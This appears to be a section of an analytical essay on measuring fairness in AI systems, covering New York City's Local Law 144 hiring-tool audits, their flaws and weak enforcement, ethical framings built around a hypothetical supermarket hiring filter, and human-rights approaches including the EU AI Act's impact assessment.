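Statistical parity does badly on the first check. If the company advertises mainly to men and the software advances half of the men and half of the few women who apply, the gap in selection rates is zero. It is also zero if the software picks the best half of the men and a random half of the women, many of whom will then do poorly at interview.

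Improving the measure requires some agreement about what fairness includes. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, and Mittelstadt says the same of transparency and privacy. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes about fairness metrics are usually about values, and that conducting them in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part. If one manager thinks fairness means treating equally qualified applicants alike, and another thinks the company should also make up for unequal schooling, better statistics won't settle their disagreement. But if both hold the first view and disagree only about whether exam grades or a work sample better indicates ability, they can find out by seeing how the people they hire perform.

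Many disputes involve both values and facts. In the COMPAS dispute, which errors matter most is partly a question of values, while how far arrests misrepresent who reoffends is a question of fact. An auditor can separate the two without the objective moral truths that LaCroix and Luccioni think an ethics benchmark would need, because checking whether a metric fits a stated idea of fairness doesn't require proving that the idea is right.

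### What researchers measure

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers. Each was meant to test whether an AI system meets one of the eleven principles in the survey by Jobin and colleagues. Fairness accounted for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. The other seven principles, including dignity, responsibility and solidarity, together accounted for about a tenth.

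Most of the measures assessed the model (57.3%) or its output (42.6%), and some assessed both. About a quarter covered how users interact with the output, and 16.2% covered the data. Very few covered a whole system. The main exception was sustainability, where 15 of 17 measures did, for example by adding up the energy the system consumes.

Rismani and colleagues borrowed terms from safety engineering to judge what the measures could reveal about harm. An attribute is an observable property, and a criterion is the limit of what is acceptable. A system that goes past the limit is in a hazardous state, which may or may not lead to harm. The HONEST score, for instance, is the share of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive words. It measures an attribute of the output but doesn't show whether anyone read the words or was hurt by them.

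Only 213 of the measures (26.9%) had an explicit criterion, and few of the papers discussed where the limit should be. A team that finds offensive words in 2% of completions can't tell from the score alone whether to release the model. Many fairness measures had a criterion, but it was often exact equality between groups, which real systems rarely achieve. Practitioners then have to decide how much inequality to accept.

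Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. None of the papers discussed how to use its measure for long-term monitoring. All 205 measures that related to harm to society as a whole concerned either people's understanding of a system or its use of energy and other resources, and none concerned politics, culture or the economy.

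How the team chose papers explains part of this result. They included only papers that proposed a measure, and they looked mainly in computing databases, where their search covered January 2017 to August 2023. Researchers who follow patients or benefit claimants for years after a decision are more likely to publish in medical or economics journals, and may well use someone else's measure. So the review is a poor guide to whether anyone has linked these measures to harm. It is better evidence about the people who design the measures, who seem to release them without checking that they track the intended harm.

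More recent evaluations, such as Amsterdam's pilot, follow systems into use, but the city still counted flags rather than measuring their consequences. A more demanding test would record the gap in false positive rates between groups at several welfare offices, then follow the people the model had wrongly flagged. If offices with larger gaps also had larger differences between groups in missed rent or unpaid bills, the metric would have some predictive validity. Otherwise, closing the gap might do little for a city's residents.

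### New York's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). It covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion and substantially influences the decision. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

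The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the group that does best:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

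This is exactly the limit in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which can prompt an investigation. If the tool had advanced 39 women instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the limit. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the audit requirement, and the city's Commission on Human Rights enforces the ban on discrimination.

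The ratio also depends on who is counted. Suppose another 20 people applied and left the question about sex blank. The audit must state how many there were, but it leaves them out of the ratio, which stays at 0.8. Suppose all 20 were women. If the tool advanced none of them, the true rate for women was 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the true ratio was 0.67. If it advanced all of them, the rate was 60 out of 120, or 50%, and the ratio was 1.

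Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how often the tool selects people whose sex or race is unknown. This would not always narrow the range. Suppose the tool advanced nine of the 20, close to the average rate for everyone else. If those nine were men and the other 11 were women, the ratio would still be 0.67. Persuading more applicants to answer the question is a more reliable remedy.

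Many tools give applicants a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these tools, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, which few employers would use as a cut-off. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and they are 15 men and five women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

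The ratio doesn't measure whether the people the tool rejected could have done the job, or what happened to the rest at interview. The law also requires results only by sex and by race or ethnicity, so an audit can satisfy it without checking whether a tool screens out older, pregnant or disabled applicants.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, where each audit covers one tool and one type of job. Their results look quite different depending on what one counts:

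| What Gerchick and colleagues counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Sets of results, such as one tool's results by race, with at least one ratio below 0.8 | 23% |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing data belonged to that group | 70% |
| Ratios that could be below 0.8 if those applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest | 28% |

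All the published ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with such a ratio, a non-white group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The remaining sets had no clear pattern.

The 53% figure is not the share of tools that discriminate, because an audit may contain a dozen or more ratios, some of which describe very few people. Suppose the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 50%, and members of a group of 20 people have the same chance of being selected. Through luck alone, the smaller group's rate will fall below 40%, and its ratio below 0.8, about 13% of the time. With five such groups, at least one ratio will fall below 0.8 about half the time. Chance matters much less in audits that cover thousands of applicants. The law lets auditors leave out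 any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removes some of the least reliable ratios but often leaves Native Hawaiian and American Indian applicants with no result.

The 70% figure is a worst case, and Gerchick and colleagues say its assumption is unlikely to hold. They present it because missing data were so common. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Even under the milder assumption, more than a quarter of the ratios could be below 0.8.

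Other faults make it doubtful that some of the audits measured anything. The law allows auditors to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. One auditor gave imaginary applicants scores from a random number generator, and another's test data produced the same selection rate for every group. The law also lets employers that use the same tool pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. This should be impossible, since the law compares every group with the group that has the highest rate, but some auditors had used a different group.

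Companies nevertheless made strong claims about the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants covered. Another auditor declared whether each tool had "passed", including tools for which it lacked most applicants' demographic data. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which this firm had failed a tool.

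### The audits nobody can find

Most employers have published neither a bias audit nor a notice to applicants. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students look into 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although nearly all of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

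Nobody outside the companies can tell whether this is mass disobedience, although it looks that way. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Suppose two companies buy the same software. One gives its score a weight of 40%, and the interview and references 30% each. The other gives the interview 40%, and the score and references 30% each. Only the first company has to commission an audit, and each company judges for itself how much weight it gives the score. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

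Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing audit may mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, has posted the report somewhere hard to find, or is breaking the law. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

Some employers seem to have been choosing which results to publish. In a related study, auditors said in interviews that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths limit, but only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published reports were below 0.8. (This can be consistent with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found, because they counted a whole audit if it had even one low ratio.) Several of the auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then didn't publish the audit. One employer took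 down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have stopped using the tool, and it didn't reply when the researchers asked.

Selective publication can make audit results look much better than they are overall. If half of 100 tools have a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish all of the good results but only one in ten of the bad ones, the public will see 55 audits, of which 50 (91%) are good.

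Employers have a financial reason to behave this way. A low ratio could help an applicant who sues for discrimination, and such cases can cost far more than the fine for publishing nothing, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The law adds to the problem by requiring employers to disclose evidence against themselves without protecting those who do. One employer told the researchers that it complies by not using automated tools for jobs in New York, though it uses them elsewhere. Whether applicants in New York are better off depends on how fair the employer's recruiters are, and no law requires an audit of them.

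The law was also meant to help job seekers avoid biased tools, but few could use it that way. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained its results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. An applicant can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't oblige the employer to offer one.

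### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Because these violations are only potential and one company may account for several, the number of companies that broke the law could be lower than 17. Still, the checks are not very reliable if two sets of officials can review the same documents and reach such different counts.

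The agency had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. A working helpline would solve only part of the problem, since people seldom know that software has rejected them, and even more rarely know that it rejects people like them more often than others. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) adds that the agency admitted to having little expertise of its own but often failed to ask the city's technology office whether the law covered a particular tool.

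The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper told employers to prepare for stricter enforcement. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post by Timko and Schmidt on the blog of DCI Consulting, which conducts audits under the law, gave the same advice. Both firms sell services to worried employers, so they have an interest in predicting stricter enforcement.

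There is some independent reason to expect a change in enforcement. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025, and in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. Since then the agency has become more assertive. Its commissioner, Samuel Levine, formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), describes the agency's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. It is still unclear whether this will lead to penalties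 under Local Law 144.

### The case for audits

The strongest argument for the law is that it made its critics' studies possible, since even a bad audit leaves a record that others can examine for flaws. Before 2023, outsiders had almost no figures on how hiring software treated different groups. Gerchick and colleagues have now put the results of 116 audits into a public dataset, with code that others can use to add new ones. The Comptroller's staff could recheck the city's work because employers had posted the documents.

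Published measurements can also lead to repairs, as they did after *Gender Shades*. In that case, outside researchers chose the test, named the companies and later retested them. Under Local Law 144, however, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and in practice it can often decide whether anyone sees the result.

Legislators could fix many of these faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep all audits on one public website. Registration would make missing audits much easier to spot, provided the law also covered every tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues also want audits to identify the version of the tool, show how missing data could change the results, and report ratios at more points than the median. They expect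 that even all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough.

Other states have taken different approaches. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and it bans using postcodes as a stand-in for protected groups. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when someone sues. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, though the public may learn nothing about the results unless a case goes to court.

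New York could attach consequences to an audit ratio below 0.8, but this would encourage employers to manipulate the ratio. A company whose tool advances 50 men and 35 women could give five more women a first phone call and then reject them. The published ratio would rise from 0.7 to 0.8, but the same people would get the jobs. An audit that followed applicants to the final offer would be harder to manipulate in this way.

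Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or had no effect. The agency could use its new resources to try to find out. It could choose at random which employers to inspect first, while researchers sent matched pairs of CVs to those employers and to others not yet inspected. If the inspected employers treated the pairs more equally than the others did, that would be good evidence that enforcing the law helps applicants. Researchers could also use the replies to check the impact ratio, since a tool with a good ratio should not favour one of two equally qualified people because of sex or race.

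## Framings based on character, relationships, justice and power

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 10,000 applications a year for 1,000 jobs, half from men and half from women. It buys software that rejects anyone who has been out of work for more than a year, because the chain's records show that such people quit sooner. The software rejects 1,250 men and 1,750 women, so 75% of the men and 65% of the women get through. The impact ratio for women is 0.65/0.75, or 0.87, which is above the four-fifths threshold. If the ratios by race are similar, the chain can publish its audit, as Local Law 144 requires in New York City, and keep using the software.

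The 3,000 people the filter rejected include parents who stayed at home with small children, people who have recovered from cancer and former prisoners. Neither the impact ratio nor a general commitment to fairness settles whether the chain has wronged them. Some ethicists therefore want to start by asking what sort of people build such a filter, who has to live with it, what the rejected applicants can still do, or who had the power to decide.

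### Better developers

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, concerns a person's character rather than the rules they follow. The philosopher Shannon Vallor applied it to technology in a 2016 book. She argued that nobody can foresee the effects of new technologies well enough to write fixed rules for them, so people need "technomoral virtues" such as humility and courage.

Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, drew up a list of virtues for AI companies. He took the principles that recur in surveys of guidelines and asked which traits would lead a developer to satisfy them without being told to. Four traits covered all the principles: justice, honesty, responsibility and care. An honest developer, for example, admits mistakes whether or not a guideline requires transparency. He added two virtues that help people live up to the others, prudence, by which he means recognising one's own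 biases, and fortitude, by which he means the courage to speak up.

If an engineer at the supermarket's software vendor notices that the filter removes many carers, the virtue of care is why this matters to her, and fortitude is what enables her to report it to a manager who wants to release the product on Friday.

Hagendorff wants companies to cultivate these traits through discussion groups, practice scenarios and public commitments. He also wants managers to set an example and reduce time pressure. He distrusts schemes that reward good conduct and fine bad conduct, because some people may stop seeing the conduct as a moral question and happily pay the fine. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) derives more familiar measures from virtue ethics, including ethics boards, continuing education and datasheets. People who start from principles recommend the same measures,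 so switching to virtue ethics might make little difference at work.

The main objection is that good people work under bad incentives. The vendor's customers pay for low staff turnover, and if the engineer refuses to build the filter, the vendor can give the job to someone else. Hagendorff accepts that financial pressure can override virtue. He even cites an experiment in which the noise of a lawnmower affected whether people helped someone. This is awkward for his theory, because if so small a thing can change behaviour, character may explain less of it than he needs. (Researchers have also struggled to reproduce some of the other psychology he relies on, such as experiments in which a mere reminder of money made people less helpful.)

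He replies that fortitude helps people resist such pressures, and that outside audits and public participation can help where virtue fails. The second point is stronger, but it relies on institutions rather than character. So does his advice to reduce time pressure, which is probably the most useful item on his list.

Good character also doesn't give people the facts they need. A just engineer who doesn't know that long career gaps are more common among women will build the filter and see nothing wrong with it.

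Hagendorff describes his programme without testing it. He points to research in which ethics professors behaved no better than other academics, and to the experiment with the ACM's code. Both are reasons to doubt that knowing about ethics is enough, but neither shows that training in virtue works. The closest evidence that it does is the study of Finnish students, which had no comparison group. A company could run a better test by training randomly chosen teams, then planting a harmful rule in the projects of both trained and untrained teams. The training would have succeeded if the trained teams reported the rule more often than the untrained ones, especially when reporting it meant missing a deadline.

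### Starting with the people who were rejected

Care ethicists think morality begins with the needs of particular people who depend on one another, and are wary of universal rules. In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) develops a related view she calls relational ethics. She draws on Black feminist thought, on a branch of cognitive science that treats knowing as something people do together, and on ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person becomes a person through relationships with others.

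Her main argument is that people harmed by software are better placed to recognise the harm than the people who build it, who come mostly from privileged groups and seldom experience it. Work on ethics should therefore start with the people harmed. On this view, the supermarket should talk to the carers and former prisoners it rejects before it computes any ratios.

Birhane also wants data scientists to put understanding ahead of prediction. The chain found that people with long gaps quit sooner and used this pattern to reject them. She would want the chain to ask why they quit. If the reason is that managers change shifts at two days' notice, which makes childcare impossible to arrange, the chain could fix its rota and keep its staff. Adjusting the filter until the ratios were equal would not reveal this problem.

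She deliberately offers no list of solutions and admits that some practical questions are hard, such as how to consult people about harms that neither they nor the designers can see. The supermarket's applicants, for instance, don't know that the rule exists.

St Johns makes the sharpest criticism in *Against Relationality*, arguing that an ethics based mainly on lived experience becomes a contest between groups with competing experiences. At the supermarket, carers, school leavers and current staff can all speak from experience, but they may want different rules. The supermarket has 1,000 jobs whatever rule it uses, so each carer it hires takes the place of someone else, perhaps a school leaver looking for a first job. Current staff, who have to cover the shifts when people quit, may like the rule as it is.

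Birhane would give priority to the people a system harms most, and she expects communities and data workers to keep renegotiating what counts as fair. That priority probably puts the applicants ahead of the current staff, but it doesn't rank the carer, the former prisoner and the school leaver. She doesn't say who should decide between those three or how they should do it.

Other parts of the criticism are weaker. St Johns objects that ubuntu and other African traditions include patriarchy and social hierarchy, but people can use an idea from a tradition without accepting the rest of it. *Beyond the Algorithm*, which discusses medical AI in Africa, treats ubuntu as a family of theories that African scholars debate rather than a description of what Africans really believe. St Johns also accuses Birhane of rejecting statistics, but Birhane cites error rates and says technical work can be part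 of the remedy. The complaint is still partly right, because the supermarket's 3,000 rejected applicants have never met, and nobody would know how many there were without counting them.

Birhane judges success by whether life gets materially better for the people most affected. The chain could work with rejected applicants to redesign its hiring in some randomly chosen regions, then see whether more people like them get and keep jobs there than in other regions. Her paper is a philosophical argument and includes no such test.

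### Whom the field writes about

There is more evidence on whether researchers pay attention to the people AI harms. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) reviewed 526 papers, nearly everything published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and AIES, the field's two leading conferences. They classed a paper as concrete if it dealt with an existing technology or particular people, and as abstract if it relied on hypothetical cases, universal principles or mathematics alone. They also judged how seriously each paper treated the unequal effects of AI on different groups.

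| Share of papers | 2018 | 2021 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 41% | 59% | 52% |
| Substantial discussion of unequal effects | 12% | 37% | 26% |
| No mention of any effect on people | 61% | 29% | 40% |

Another 31% of the papers mentioned unequal effects only in passing, and most of these didn't name the group concerned. Researchers who did name groups concentrated on a few. Race came up in 102 papers and gender in 89, but age came up in only 14 and disability in five, so an applicant with a two-year gap after cancer treatment would have found little about people like her.

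The reviewers also found that in many papers, researchers used the COMPAS data to test a fairness method without asking how the data came about or whether a better risk score would benefit the defendants.

These numbers support the complaint that the field often discussed harm without saying who was harmed, though this was clearly improving by 2021. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the research. Birhane and colleagues annotated only the abstract, introduction and closing sections of each paper. A useful proof about fairness metrics would count as abstract and might count as ignoring people altogether. Pairs of annotators agreed almost perfectly, but they were applying a shared view of what good work looks like, and some of their verdicts are debatable. For example, one project with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office predicted rearrests so that social services could prepare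 to help. They classed it as inadequate because it paid too little attention to racism in criminal justice. The review also can't show whether papers that named a group helped that group.

### What applicants can still do

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, not just by what they own. For example, a library book is no use to someone who can't read, or who lives 50 miles from the library and has no way to get there.

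London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn this into a formal model of how an AI system can help or wrong someone. It covers people who never use the system themselves, such as a job seeker whose application a filter rejects. The basic equation is

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* stands for a person's resources, *s* for the society she lives in, *c* for her own characteristics, such as health and skills, and *f* for how she uses what she has. The result, *b*, is a way of living. All the ways of living within her reach make up her freedom, *Q*. Some of these keep her above a minimum level on every basic capability, such as health, physical safety and control over her surroundings, and they make up her real freedom, *Q*\*. London and Heidari set two conditions that a system must meet to be morally permissible:

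1. It must not empty *Q*\*. She must still have at least one way of living above all the minimums.
2. It must not take away her best options, judged by her own values, unless it leaves her something at least as good.

Suppose Sara has spent two years caring for her children. She wants a decent income and time with them, and she rates each of her options from 0 to 10 on both.

| Option | Income | Time with children |
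|---|---|---|
| Supermarket, day shifts | 6 | 7 |
| Warehouse, night shifts | 8 | 3 |
| Cleaning, split shifts | 5 | 5 |

Cleaning is worse than the supermarket on both counts, so it isn't one of her best options. The other two jobs are, because each is better than the other on one count. London and Heidari don't add the ratings together, since they doubt that everything in a life can be measured on a single scale. If the filter rejects Sara, neither of the remaining jobs gives her at least a 6 and a 7, so the filter breaks the second condition. It breaks the first only if neither job keeps her above the minimums.

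Under this model, how wrong a rule is therefore depends on what other options people have. The same rule does more damage in a town with one large employer, or in a city where every employer has bought the same hiring filter.

It also separates wrongs that people often lump together as bias. Suppose the software hides night shifts from parents for their own good. London and Heidari accept this paternalism only if the supermarket knows what the parent would choose, the parent is unaware of some important fact and cannot be told, and the burden on her is proportionate. The supermarket could tell her the hours and let her decide, so hiding the shifts is wrong even if it affects mothers and fathers equally.

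The model works poorly when opportunities are scarce. If the last job at a supermarket chain is among the best options for both Sara and another applicant, the chain must break the second condition for one of them, even if the manager who chooses is perfectly fair. If a job instead counted as within Sara's reach only once it was offered to her, the condition would permit any rejection, including a bigoted one. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model doesn't rank people's claims against each other, and they leave that to theories of justice. Their conditions are more useful for comparing hiring rules than for judging each rejection.

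People also disagree about justice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, which argues against imposing egalitarian accounts of bias, describes a bank whose algorithm lends less often to an ethnic minority. The gap disappears after controlling for income, assets, education and credit history, but past discrimination has worsened all of these for the minority. Some people would call the algorithm biased and others would call it accurate. London and Heidari can reply that their minimum doesn't require agreement about equality or the good life, because Sara needs her health and some control over her surroundings whatever she wants to do. This is a fairly good defence of having a minimum, though people could still argue about how high it should be.

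To see whether a new hiring rule worked, the chain would have to follow both the applicants it rejected and those it hired. The rule would have worked if, a year later, fewer of them had fallen below the minimums and more had work that suited their own plans. London and Heidari leave this kind of empirical work to future research, and they warn against turning their conditions into an automatic compliance check.

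### Who gets to decide

Sara might get a suitable job and still have had no say in the rule that nearly kept her from it. Kalluri (2020), in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair*, wants researchers to ask how a system shifts power. Kalluri argues that most researchers work on giving decision-makers accurate information, and few work for the people the data describe. Those people need ways to investigate, contest, influence or even dismantle a system. The supermarket's filter fits Kalluri's criticism because it gives the chain an estimate of how likely applicants are to quit but gives applicants no information about how often the chain changes its shifts.

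Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, connect today's imbalances of power to colonial history through "coloniality", the relations of power that outlast colonial rule. They propose three tactics: developers should question their own assumptions as they build, people at the centre of the industry should learn from those at its margins, and both should renew the communities and political ties that make change possible. Suppose an American vendor sells the filter to an employer in Nairobi, where it classifies ten years of informal market trading as unemployment. On the decolonial view, Kenyan workers should help decide what counts as work, even if the vendor could fix this particular error by adding a box for informal work.

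These critics face a serious difficulty, because people can use power badly, including people who have little of it. If the supermarket gave its shop workers a veto over hiring rules, they might keep this one. The critics can answer that power should go to those who have least, which here means the rejected applicants. But to defend that answer they need an account of what people owe one another, so they can't replace questions about justice with questions about power.

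In *Equity Bias*, Lockwood (2026) sympathizes with critical approaches such as Design Justice, a movement for letting affected communities lead design. But she thinks these approaches have had limited influence because they lack concrete methods that work inside existing institutions.

In August 2026 Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed something more concrete, a "power test" for audits of consequential AI systems. It has four questions, which an auditor at the supermarket might answer like this:

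| Question | What the auditor looks for | At the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the goal and the proxies, and what the alternatives were | Head office wanted fewer people to quit and never considered steadier shifts |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and model, and whether the buyer can test it or switch supplier | The vendor, whose contract forbids testing |
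| Who benefits, and who bears the errors? | Savings, but also delays, paperwork and appeals passed on to others | The chain saves on recruitment, and applicants lose jobs |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can get information, correct their data, reach a responsible person and obtain a timely remedy | Nobody, since applicants don't know about the rule |

Ragnedda and Ruiu want to add these questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews, without creating a new regulator. They worry about "bias laundering", in which an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, an auditor checks only the technical work that follows, and the public takes the audit as approval of the whole. They think that with the test, no one could have treated the difference between cost and medical need in the hospital software as a minor detail.

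That is too optimistic. The manufacturer could have written "we predict cost" on the form and carried on. Most of the test is questions with no pass mark, so the supermarket could truthfully give the answers in the table and keep its filter. New York's audit law has the same gap.

The question about contesting decisions is the most promising, because an auditor can check the answer by trying. She could submit 100 applications whose records show a false career gap, ask the chain to correct the errors and count how many it fixed before the jobs were filled. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's goals before anyone uses it. Amsterdam's experience shows why "influence" needs a precise definition. The city consulted its Participation Council and then went ahead despite the council's objections.

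For these critics, success would mean that applicants could change or remove the rule, not just that the chain treated them better. The power test is new, so there is little evidence on whether it would help applicants do that.

### An offer that divides the four

So far the supermarket could follow all this advice at once by encouraging its engineers to speak up, talking to rejected applicants, finding out what other jobs they can get and setting up an appeals process. The advice diverges if the vendor offers an upgrade that allows applicants with a long gap to upload medical records, proof of caring duties or a prison release letter. The software will let through anyone whose reason it accepts. Suppose this restores 1,500 of the 3,000.

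Someone who judges by capabilities has a strong reason to accept, since 1,500 people regain a chance at a job. But London and Heidari warn that an employer could coerce people by demanding private information in return for access to job openings, so this person would need to know how many other employers were hiring. A critic who follows Kalluri would probably refuse, because the chain would learn far more about its applicants while they gained no power over the chain.

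On Birhane's view, the chain should ask the applicants, who may well disagree with one another. A cancer survivor might gladly send a doctor's letter, while a former prisoner may expect his letter to count against him. Virtue ethics gives the least definite advice. An honest engineer would tell the chain that it could drop the rule and collect no medical records, but she might still build the upgrade if the chain refused.

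The four standards can also disagree about a result. Suppose the chain turns down the upgrade and drops the rule in half its regions, chosen at random. After a year, people with long gaps hold 200 more jobs there than in the other regions, and hardly anyone has quit early. Someone who judges by what people are able to do would have good evidence of success. A critic concerned with power could accept these figures and point out that the chain can bring the rule back at any time and no applicant could stop it.

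## Framings based on rights, context and system safety

Rejected applicants could stop the supermarket chain from bringing back its filter if they had a legal right against it and a court willing to enforce that right. People who approach AI through human rights start from this idea. Others start from the established practices of a field such as medicine or welfare, or from the methods engineers use to prevent accidents. All of them judge both the model and the institution that uses it.

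Suppose a European city pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and is considering software to find overpayments. The software would search the city's files and every household's bank transactions, and flag about 1,000 households a year for investigation.

### Rights, duties and remedies

A rights-holder is a person with a claim that others must respect, and a duty-bearer is whoever must respect that claim. Here the tenants hold rights to privacy, social security and a fair hearing, and the city bears the matching duties. Human rights treaties mainly bind states. Companies have a responsibility to respect rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) explains how those principles apply to businesses that buy and use AI.

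A government may limit most rights, including privacy, if it has a legal basis and a legitimate aim. The limit must also be necessary, meaning roughly that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim about as well, and proportionate, meaning that the gain justifies the intrusion. If the city violates a tenant's rights, she is entitled to a remedy, such as an order restoring her payments.

Suppose the software would find 300 overpayments a year, while a clear letter asking households to confirm their income would find 280. The city would be searching 10,000 bank accounts to find 20 more overpayments. A judge could call the search unnecessary, because the letter does nearly as well, or disproportionate, because 20 more overpayments don't justify it. If the letter found only 50, the city would have a much stronger argument for the search. An auditor who only compared the software's error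 rates between groups would have no reason to look at the letter.

Courts can stop the use of a system that violates human rights. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, which linked records from Dutch government agencies to pick out people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The ruling did not forbid such software in general, and Rotterdam kept using its own welfare-fraud model until 2021.

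### Whether rights are any clearer than principles

On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, sponsored by thirteen states, without a vote. Yuval Shany, writing in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*, calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights. The resolution calls on states to consider human rights when they regulate AI and to take appropriate measures against harm. Its preamble calls for impact assessments and lists transparency, explainability, accountability, "meaningful human oversight" and access to effective remedies. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

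Much of that list could have come from an ethics guideline. Council resolutions don't bind states, and the phrase "appropriate measures" gives a city about as much discretion as a promise to be fair would. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked in September for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

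It is therefore fair to call the resolution vague, but much less fair to say the same of rights that courts enforce. The European Convention on Human Rights covers private life in two sentences, which are no more precise than most AI principles. They are usable because judges have spent decades applying them to particular cases, and governments have to obey the judgments. But a court usually acts only after someone sues, and a tenant can't sue over a search she doesn't know about.

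### The EU's impact assessment

An impact assessment is supposed to find such problems before anyone is harmed. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before an organisation first uses certain high-risk systems. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* page, this applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The city would probably have to carry out an assessment, and so would a bank with a credit model. The supermarket would not, even though the Act generally treats hiring software as high-risk.

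The assessment has six parts:

1. How the organisation will use the system.
2. How long and how often it will use it.
3. Which people the system is likely to affect.
4. What specific harms those people may suffer.
5. How staff will oversee the system.
6. What the organisation will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The organisation then has to send the results to a regulator.

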